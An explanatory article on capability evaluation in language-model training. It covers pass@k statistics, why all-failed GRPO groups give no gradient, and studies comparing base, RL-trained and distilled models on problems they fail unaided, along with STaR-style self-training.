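# Training language models on earlier correct solutions to problems they fail unaided, and what it shows about hidden capability

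## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. A model given the same mathematics problem twice will usually write two different solutions, and one may be right and the other wrong. Testing whether the model can solve the problem therefore requires several attempts and a count of the correct ones. Sometimes the count is still zero after hundreds of attempts. Developers then train the model using a correct solution from some earlier effort, and afterwards it solves the problem from the problem statement alone.

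When the model scored zero, it may have lacked the ability, which training then added, or it may have had the ability all along but shown it too rarely to appear in a few hundred samples. The difference matters to anyone who tests models, because most tests measure unaided performance, which is what a model achieves from the problem alone, without a hint, the opening of a solution, extra software or further training.

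In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 hard mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts at each. They kept sampling from the same, unchanged model until it had written one correct solution to each problem. They then trained the model with a method they call PrefixRL, which included practice at finishing those solutions from partway through. After this training, the model solved many of the problems without help.

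So the 512 failures showed only that a correct solution was rare, not that it was impossible. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 512 failures in a row is (1 − p)^512. For p = 1/1000, that is about 60 percent. Such a run becomes unlikely (below 5 percent) only when p is above roughly 0.6 percent, and it can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, or from zero.

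Models also fail for different reasons. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at one problem by a model that could run code. Four attempts used all 8,192 allowed tokens without running any code, and a fifth hit a limit after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a wrong algorithm. Only those three give much evidence about whether the model understood the problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *POPE* that short token limits make easy problems look hard. They add that such problems seldom cause trouble in training, since the model learns to write more compactly.

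### Models, traces and kinds of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length. A *base model* is the model from which a given training run starts, whatever training it has already had. A *pretrained base model* has had only pretraining. Papers use these terms loosely. Setlur and colleagues write of a "base (pre-trained) LLM", yet their Llama had already gone through instruction tuning and then five passes over a large collection of reasoning texts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" for a pretrained Qwen, an instruction-tuned Qwen, and a Qwen trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Readers can then credit pretraining with an ability that the model may have learned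 from a stronger model's solutions in the stage just before the run being studied.

A *trace* is all the text a model writes while solving a problem, including its reasoning and answer. A *verifier* is an automatic check that marks the trace correct or incorrect. It runs unit tests on programs, but for mathematics it normally compares only the final answer with a known one, so a lucky guess counts as a success (one problem Setlur and colleagues print has the answer 3). A *scaffold* is software around a model that adds search, tools, checking or repeated attempts.

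The most direct way to use a correct trace is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the trace more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. When another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the traces, the procedure is called *distillation*, and the outcome depends on how good that other model was.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL) *with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several attempts at a problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. This method doesn't require ready-made solutions.

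In ordinary RL the attempts are *on-policy*, which means that the model being trained has just written them ("policy" is the RL word for the model as a rule for choosing the next token). Data from another model, a person, or a much earlier version of the same model is *off-policy*. Off-policy text is awkward to train on because the model gives it low probability. A person's proof, for example, may take steps that the model would almost never write. The model's own solution can have the same problem if it was found by *rejection sampling*, which means sampling repeatedly and keeping only the attempts that the verifier accepts. If it took a thousand attempts to find one correct solution, that solution is rare among the model's outputs, and Setlur and colleagues class such traces as "very off-policy" even though the same model wrote them.

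### Counting successes with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate. The obvious way is to draw k samples and see whether any is right, but the result jumps about from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming models, gave the estimator that has since become standard. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

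pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only failures.

If 3 of 10 samples succeed, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three samples and 35 ways to pick three failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

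A model can solve far more problems when it is allowed many attempts instead of one. Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of 164 hand-written programming problems on the first attempt and 70.2 percent within 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues show one problem that a single attempt solves only 0.5 percent of the time. A tester who allowed one attempt would almost always record a failure on that problem, even though 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 39 percent of the time.

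*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator needs independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. With the ten samples above, pass@8 is exactly 1 because any eight of the ten must include a success, but this is not a credible estimate. When c = 0, the estimate is exactly 0 for every k, whatever the true p. This is the situation in the puzzle, and the estimator is least informative here.

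Pass@k also depends on how the tester samples. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. For one model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to be right. A pass@k figure therefore describes a model at a particular temperature, with a particular token limit and prompt.

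A high pass@k doesn't mean that a user would get the right answer, because somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt. When Chen and colleagues used unit tests to select from 100 samples per problem, a further-trained Codex solved 77.5 percent of the problems. When they instead selected the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent.

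Researchers use pass@k to identify hard problems, but they use different sample budgets. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard if pass@k is about zero for a sufficiently large k, and they test up to 128. Cai and colleagues label a problem "Beyond" if 256 samples contain no success. Setlur and colleagues use 512. A problem that counts as hard under one budget may therefore be solved under a larger one.

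### Why a group of failures gives no gradient

RL lets the model try problems and rewards success, but it usually does not fix the trouble by itself on the hardest problems. The reason is the arithmetic in the most common algorithms.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its relatives sample a group of G attempts at each problem and compare every attempt with the group's average. If attempt i has reward r_i, its *advantage* is

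A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

The update then changes the weights along the sum of A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x), where π(y_i | x) is the probability the model gives trace y_i for problem x. A positive advantage A_i makes the trace more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the problem contributes no gradient. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards plus a small constant, but the result is still zero. (A group in which every attempt succeeds gives no gradient either, though there the model has little left to learn.) *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual loss and accuracy curves look healthy while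 advantages are collapsing to zero, so a developer may not notice the problem.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts fails completely 43 percent of the time when p = 0.1 and more than 99 percent of the time when p = 0.001. Qu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model try each of about 17,000 problems in a standard training set 32 times, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half of them. A popular remedy, *DAPO* (2025), drops every problem on which the group's accuracy is 0 or 1 and samples others until the batch is full. This keeps the dropped problems from diluting the batch, but it makes matters worse for hard problems by removing the ones the model cannot yet solve.

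Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforce-Ada* that all-failed groups are a statistical artefact of too few samples. On one set of problems, a small Qwen mathematics model scored 26.5 percent with one attempt and 81.3 percent with 256, so a larger group would have found something to reward in most cases. They also note that developers usually filter training problems for moderate difficulty beforehand. More sampling is a reasonable remedy for such problems, but the number of samples needed rises quickly outside that range. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples before a group contains both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. This is about 10 for p = 0.1 and about 1,000 for p = 0.001, and if p is exactly zero, no amount of sampling is enough.

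Another objection, which is correct, is that the zero comes from subtracting the group mean and not from RL as such. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts from one training run on primary-school word problems and found that all four attempts failed in 54.75 percent of the groups. They then replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A group of failures now pushes the model away from every attempt in it. This raised accuracy after training from 28.4 to 73.8 percent. With groups of eight, the gain shrank to about four points (from 81.7 to 85.8 percent), as one would expect if all-failed groups were the cause.

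It is doubtful that this helps much with the problems in the puzzle. Pushing a model away from wrong answers is useful when right answers already have a fair amount of probability. In Nie and colleagues' proof, the expected benefit of an all-failed group is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, p. That gradient contains a factor of p, so the benefit is close to zero when the model succeeds once in many thousands of attempts. Their measurements also suggest this, since the new rule raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2.

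*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model almost never solves in a group of attempts. A model sometimes solves one by luck. Qu and colleagues found that long enough RL on a set of hard problems produced some reward on about 6 percent of them, and in a small experiment with a single hard problem, the model learned quickly after its first success. For problems the model never solves during training, a correct trace has to come from another source.

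### Where the correct trace comes from

The correct solutions usually come from the model's own rare successes, earlier training runs, a stronger model, a scaffold, or a person. Later success on the problem may look much the same in every case, but how much of it we can credit to the model as it was before training depends on the source.

The model's own successes give the best evidence for a hidden ability. Setlur and colleagues collected their traces by sampling the unchanged model until it solved each problem, which takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The model therefore wrote every word of the correct solutions, and the verifier only marked which attempts were correct. Picking one trace out of a thousand supplies about ten bits of information, far too little to spell out a solution to a hard problem. However, the trace may have reached the right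 answer by bad reasoning, and the information from many such selections adds up over a long training run. Whether one success in ten thousand attempts counts as an ability that training merely *elicits* (makes reliable), or as so little that training in effect *creates* the ability, depends on definitions as well as evidence.

A trace from an earlier training run may not be the model's own work, even though it looks like it. A version with different weights wrote it, and the earlier training may have added the capability in question. One would have to test whether the base model can produce such a trace at all.

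When a stronger model writes the solutions, the simplest explanation of the weaker model's later success is that it learned something from the stronger one. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues have a teacher write traces for twenty problems, including ten that the student had failed to solve in 256 samples. The student is unlikely to learn a whole body of mathematics from twenty solutions, but it could learn a habit of checking or a way of setting out a problem that it lacked before.

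Scaffolds are harder to classify. The model may have written every line, while the software around it chose which lines to keep, ran the code and sent errors back. Setlur and colleagues point out that traces from elaborate search may reflect more computation than the model's architecture can carry out by itself. Such a trace is only weak evidence of what the model can do alone, though it is good evidence of what the model and software can do together.

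A human-written solution is no evidence that the model could have found it. Qu and colleagues use such solutions but never train the model to reproduce them. They show the model a short opening and reward it for reaching the right answer from there. They report that openings which make poor training targets can still considerably raise the chance of a correct attempt. Success shows that the model can continue from a good opening, but a person still chose the approach it started from.

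## What repeated sampling shows before and after training

If RL only makes rare successes more frequent, a base model should catch up with its trained version once both get enough attempts, whereas the trained model should stay ahead at any number of attempts if RL adds abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and most later work on the subject responds to that paper.

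For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with versions that other groups had trained by RL. For the other two subjects, they started from instruction-tuned or distilled models. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and generally allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt. They used values of k up to 128 on most of the mathematics sets and up to 1,024 on two competition sets. One of these was AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

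The RL-trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, one RL-trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost its lead as k increased. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

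Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On held-out problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. These losses are small compared with the gain in pass@1, and they don't always occur. With one RL algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model's pass@256 ended slightly above the base model's on all three problem sets the group used. The results are therefore better evidence that RL added little coverage than that it always removes some.

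They draw a stronger conclusion, that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | problem, earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens. For two AIME24 problems, the base model gave the RL-trained model's traces perplexities as low as those of its own likeliest traces. Two problems are very few, and the average can hide a rare step. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains one step that the base model takes once in 10,000 attempts. That step raises the perplexity by less than 1 percent, yet a tester would need about 10,000 attempts to see it.

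Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of samples (k) they tested. They infer that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns the student lacked.

### Longer training and more attempts

These RL runs may have been too short and too narrow. In 2025, Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a training recipe meant to address this. They argued that base models catch up mainly in domains where they were already well trained, and that RL can extend a model's reasoning elsewhere. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It runs GRPO for much longer than usual and uses several methods to keep the attempts varied. For instance, it penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically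 resets that reference so that the penalty doesn't constrain the model permanently.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave ProRL and its base model up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. Four of the researchers had also co-written ProRL, so hostility to the method doesn't explain the result.

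Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, because a model can miss a problem on one run and solve it on the next. But two equally good models should show about the same number of each, and here there are 3.6 times as many losses as gains.

The ProRL developers were partly right about domains, since 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. More often, the base model caught up. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96 percent of questions on the first attempt and the base model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on the first attempt and the base model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30 percent and the base model 40 percent.

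Wu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen mathematics model on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with the RL method DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8 percent to 36.0), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9 percent to 55.2). So the starting model and the problems alone don't explain the narrow coverage after RL.

### What zero successes can prove

Wu and colleagues count a question as gained when the base model scored zero, so the count depends on what a zero means. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate p that such a run leaves open at the 95 percent level:

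p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The approximation is good once n is larger than about 50.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still allowed (95%) | Chance that a true rate of 0.1% gives no success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99% |
| 16 | 17% | 98% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 512 | 0.58% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

Raising the number of attempts from 512 to 5,000 would therefore expose nearly every problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries.

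Some claims of new ability rest on far fewer attempts. *PRISM* (2026) infers that RL taught an 8-billion-parameter Granite model new problem-solving strategies, because the model's pass rate rose steadily on programming problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. Sixteen failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 17 percent, which ordinary RL can easily improve.

The bound also assumes that the tester picked the problem before sampling. A researcher who screens thousands of problems and keeps those with no successes will include some that the model can occasionally solve but failed by chance. Among problems with a true success rate of 0.3 percent, about a fifth will have no successes in 512 attempts.

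A model's true success rate on a problem can be exactly zero, but the test's sampling settings can cause this. Wu and colleagues point out that a model normally gives every possible token some probability, so every finite solution has some chance of appearing. Many testers, including Yue and colleagues, use *top-p sampling* with p set to 0.95. At each step, this method keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 95 percent of the probability and discards the rest. If every correct solution includes a token that this setting discards, no number of attempts will produce one, although another setting might.

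### Problems that models fail 1,024 times

Given many attempts, base models solve so many of the problems on the usual tests that few are left for a trained model to add. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test made of problems that small open models fail even with 1,024 attempts.

They began with 53,682 problems from two collections used for RL training. They kept only those with whole-number answers and removed any that were multiple-choice, relied on pictures or contained Chinese characters, which left 34,515. A distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then attempted each problem 16 times, and they dropped every problem it solved. They took a random portion of the rest and kept the problems on which at least one of two stronger OpenAI models, with two tries, reached the answer given in the source. This removed problems whose official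 answers were probably wrong. After a check against standard tests, 184 problems remained.

Eleven base models and ten further-trained models then each made 1,024 attempts at each of the 184 problems. The full test consists of the 181 problems on which at least one model failed every attempt. All eleven base models failed every attempt on 41 of these, which form the core set, and all twenty-one models did so on 13. The core set may contain fewer than 41 different problems, because two of the ten that the paper prints are the same question about functions modulo 17, with difficulty ratings of 6.0 and 4.5.

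By human standards the problems are ordinary. GPT-5 rated their difficulty, and the median was 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues take only the problems that its base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. The *expansion rate* is the share of these that the trained model solves at least once in its own 1,024 attempts. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, using the paper's count of how many of the 181 problems each model failed in total.

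| Trained model | Training | Base model failed | Newly solved (expansion rate) | Solved by the base model, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 (5.2%) | 33 of 66 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | RL | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 31 of 66 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | RL | 115 | 11 (9.6%) | 38 of 66 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | RL | 99 | 21 (21.2%) | 25 of 82 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) | 21 of 69 |
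| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) | 13 of 65 |

All four RL-trained models lost more problems than they gained, while both distilled models gained several times as many as they lost. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork did best among the RL models because its developers trained it at a higher temperature and controlled how varied its attempts were.

They caution that the comparison between RL and distillation is uneven. The RL models started from models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they had some of the benefit of distillation before RL began. The two Qwen3 models started from pretrained base models and had yet to gain any of that benefit.

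The low expansion rates are also hard to interpret without a control. If a problem has a true success rate of 0.05 percent, the base model has a 60 percent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a fresh set of 1,024. An untrained model could therefore show "expansion" just from being sampled again. Resampling could account for a good part of a 5 or 10 percent rate. It is much less likely to explain 59 or 66 percent, since the base model would have to be close to solving most of the problems already.

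A high expansion rate doesn't prove that training created the ability either, because it measures only how often unsolved problems become solved within a chosen number of samples. Setlur and colleagues' trained model would have a high rate, even though its base model wrote the correct solutions used in training.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

So far a success has meant a correct final answer. A model that makes a thousand attempts at a problem whose answer is a whole number below 1,000 may sometimes answer correctly by accident. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such accidents explain why base models appear to catch up. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are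 correct. It is otherwise estimated in the same way as pass@k.

One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by DAPO. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-pass@k, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The researchers attributed the Minerva result to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

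Wen and colleagues had too many traces to read themselves, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge the reasoning. The model judged each trace several times, and they report results under three rules, which accept a trace if at least one, most or all of the verdicts are favourable. Wrongly passing a few bad traces would tend to help the base model, since one accepted attempt in 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved. The opposite error is more troubling, because a judge trained on long, careful traces might reject a short but sound solution as incomplete, which would hurt the base model more than the trained one. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

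Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read traces themselves. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, they checked the questions that each model solved in under 5 percent of attempts. The base model had at least one trace with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The AIME24 samples are tiny, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on luck than the RL-trained model did.

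Even a human reader can miss a lucky answer. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME24 traces as an example of correct reasoning. In it, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound despite the arithmetic errors, so whether the trace counts as a success depends on how strict the reader is.

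Even if the judge is reliable, CoT-pass@k only sets a stricter standard for success. A base model that produces no sound trace in 1,024 attempts may still produce one in 10,000, and the 3/n bound applies to sound traces as well as to answers.

### Errors that hide an ability or imitate a new one

A verifier that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse than it is, whereas a lucky answer makes it look better. More sampling doesn't fix a faulty verifier, because every correct attempt scores zero. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined eight widely used grading tools and found weaknesses in all of them. Some tools read only the first boxed answer and miss a later correction. Others reject "5, 3, 4" when the key has "3, 4, 5", or require the word "Answer:" before the number. If RL merely teaches a model the expected format, its score on such problems can jump from zero, which looks like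 a new ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only questions with whole-number answers.

Token limits can also make a base model appear unable to solve a problem. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model had 256 attempts at each problem before and after RL. Averaged over five test sets, it newly solved 5.4 percent of the problems after RL and no longer solved 6.3 percent. The limit was 1,024 tokens on two of the sets and 2,048 on the three AIME sets, so some of the gains may be problems on which the base model reached the limit before finishing its answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave most models 32,768 tokens but the Qwen2.5 mathematics models only 4,096.

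Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of RL's benefit comes from this source. He compared 20 RL-trained models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models, all of which already reasoned at length. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly once finished, and solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing each time. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the base models scored 44 percent at that limit and the RL-trained models 68 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80 percent.

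Where the base models already had enough room, RL mostly made them right more often. The third part, which Yang calls reach, added at most 2.1 points on any of his four test sets. Eight attempts are far too few to show that a base model can't solve a problem, so Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved. After he sampled further and read the traces, the difference held up on about five of them (3.5 percent).

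RL usually makes a model's attempts more alike, so sampling both models at the same temperature might put the RL-trained model at a disadvantage when k is large. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better. Access to an outside environment can make a much larger difference. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to models that act over several rounds. On one category of task, an untrained model solved 6 percent of problems within 64 attempts when it had to answer immediately, and 84 percent when it could interact with the environment for one round.

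Contamination, in which test problems appear in a model's training data, tends to favour the base model. A base model that has partly memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in a thousand attempts, and RL will then seem to have added nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore relied most on AIME 2025, which appeared after their base model's training data ended and where the RL-trained model's lead was clearest. For the same reason, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out a large collection that some of their models had seen in pretraining.

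### Where the trained model stays ahead

At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on very rare successes. *Beyond Pass@k* quantifies this with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 1,024, about 95 percent of the weight falls on success rates below 0.3 percent. A base model can therefore score higher at k = 1,024 because of problems it solves once in 500 attempts, even when the RL-trained model solves many more problems most of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 alongside pass@1, because the two can move in opposite directions.

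The loss at large k also depends on the RL method. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), a GRPO-trained model scored 88.4 percent on GSM8K at 128 attempts, below its base model's 91.4 percent. A variant built to explore more widely reached 92.9 percent. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective and reports higher pass@k than the base model in most settings, even at large k. On AIME 2025, the new method solved only three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved. The base model gave the 15 correct traces for these problems high perplexity, unlike the RL traces that Yue and colleagues examined.

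*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger gap. It trains a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of what a program should do into formal conditions that a computer can check. After RL, the model solved 96.3 percent of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 percent for the fine-tuned model that RL started from. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL-trained model had few problems left to solve, so more sampling might narrow it further.

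*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled experiment, provides the strongest evidence that a base model does not always catch up with its RL-trained version when given enough attempts. It tests a model on 80 held-out problems at five levels of difficulty, all of which require shortcuts to fit within a limit. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained base model solved 62.5 percent of the easiest group and none of the 32 problems in the two hardest. All 32,768 attempts on those 32 problems failed, which puts the average success rate on them below about 0.01 percent. After RL, the model solved hard problems reliably within 16 attempts. Sampling the base model would not have found those solutions in any practical amount of time, though RL may have assembled them from steps the model already used on easier problems.

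## Training on complete correct solutions

The most direct way to use a correct trace is to train the model to write all of it. This gives the model something to learn from even on a problem where all its own attempts fail. The simplest version uses only traces the model wrote itself.

### Self-training on a model's own solutions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a loop. They start with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. The model reads the examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question. They fine-tune the model on the solutions whose final answer is right, then have it attempt the questions again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained model to limit overfitting, and the loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

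The procedure is close to RL. If J is the expected number of correct answers, its gradient is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer correct) × ∇ log π(trace | question) ]

The indicator 1(answer correct) is zero for a wrong answer, so discarding wrong traces has the same effect as weighting each trace by the indicator. Self-training therefore has the same weakness as RL on hard problems. A question the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to training, and after some rounds the model stops solving new questions.

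For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then remove the answer from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning as if the model had written it without a hint. They call this *rationalization*. On a multiple-choice question with five options, the hint provides only about 2.3 bits of information, and the model writes the reasoning itself.

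They tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life.

| Training given to GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Self-training without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
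| Self-training with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the result nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, since showing a model the answer is of little use if the model can't work out the steps that lead to it. It produced usable traces for only 0.5 percent of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 8.5 percent on CommonsenseQA.

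The most striking change was in addition. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. One round of training with rationalization raised this to 32 percent, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5 percent of sums right overall, for numbers of up to five digits. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer numbers to the training, the model also solved many sums with nine or ten digits. It had not trained on sums that long, so it can't have memorised the answers. However, people had supplied the column-by-column method in the worked examples, and the training made the model reliable at using it.

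Self-training needs a starting model that does better than chance. The older, smaller GPT-2 could not begin to improve this way even on addition. Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning into the training data. A guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, and some accepted solutions restated the question as if it were a reason. Zelikman and colleagues tried collecting more correct answers by sampling at higher temperatures, but the resulting models were worse, because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

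Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the accepted traces as correct reasoning gets rarer. Suppose a model guesses the right answer to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it also reasons its way there once in ten attempts, about 1 percent of the accepted traces are lucky guesses. If it reasons its way there only once in 1,000, half of them are. Self-training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which compares its method mainly with STaR, describes this harm as often large.

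Formal proofs avoid lucky guesses because a computer checks every step. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its proofs in Lean, a language built for this kind of checking. In each round, the current best model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and the proofs that pass the check go into the fine-tuning data. Theorem-proving researchers call this *expert iteration*. It still depends on the model finding at least one proof by itself.

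### Copying a stronger model

A stronger model can supply traces for problems that the student never solves. On the MATH-Beyond problems, the distilled models gained far more than the RL-trained ones, but the two groups had started from different models. For a closer comparison, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in several ways on about 45,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 had written a correct solution of at most 8,192 tokens for each problem. Their own method, LUFFY, mixes DeepSeek-R1's traces into RL.

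| Training | Six mathematics tests, average | AIME 2025 | Three tests outside mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.5% | 15.3% | 57.3% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 44.1% | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2% | 23.1% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 23.1% | 57.8% |

Ordinary RL, which used none of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, raised the mathematics average slightly more than SFT did, so the model could make most of that gain by learning from its own attempts. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 7 points higher than RL on AIME 2025, but almost 10 points lower outside mathematics.

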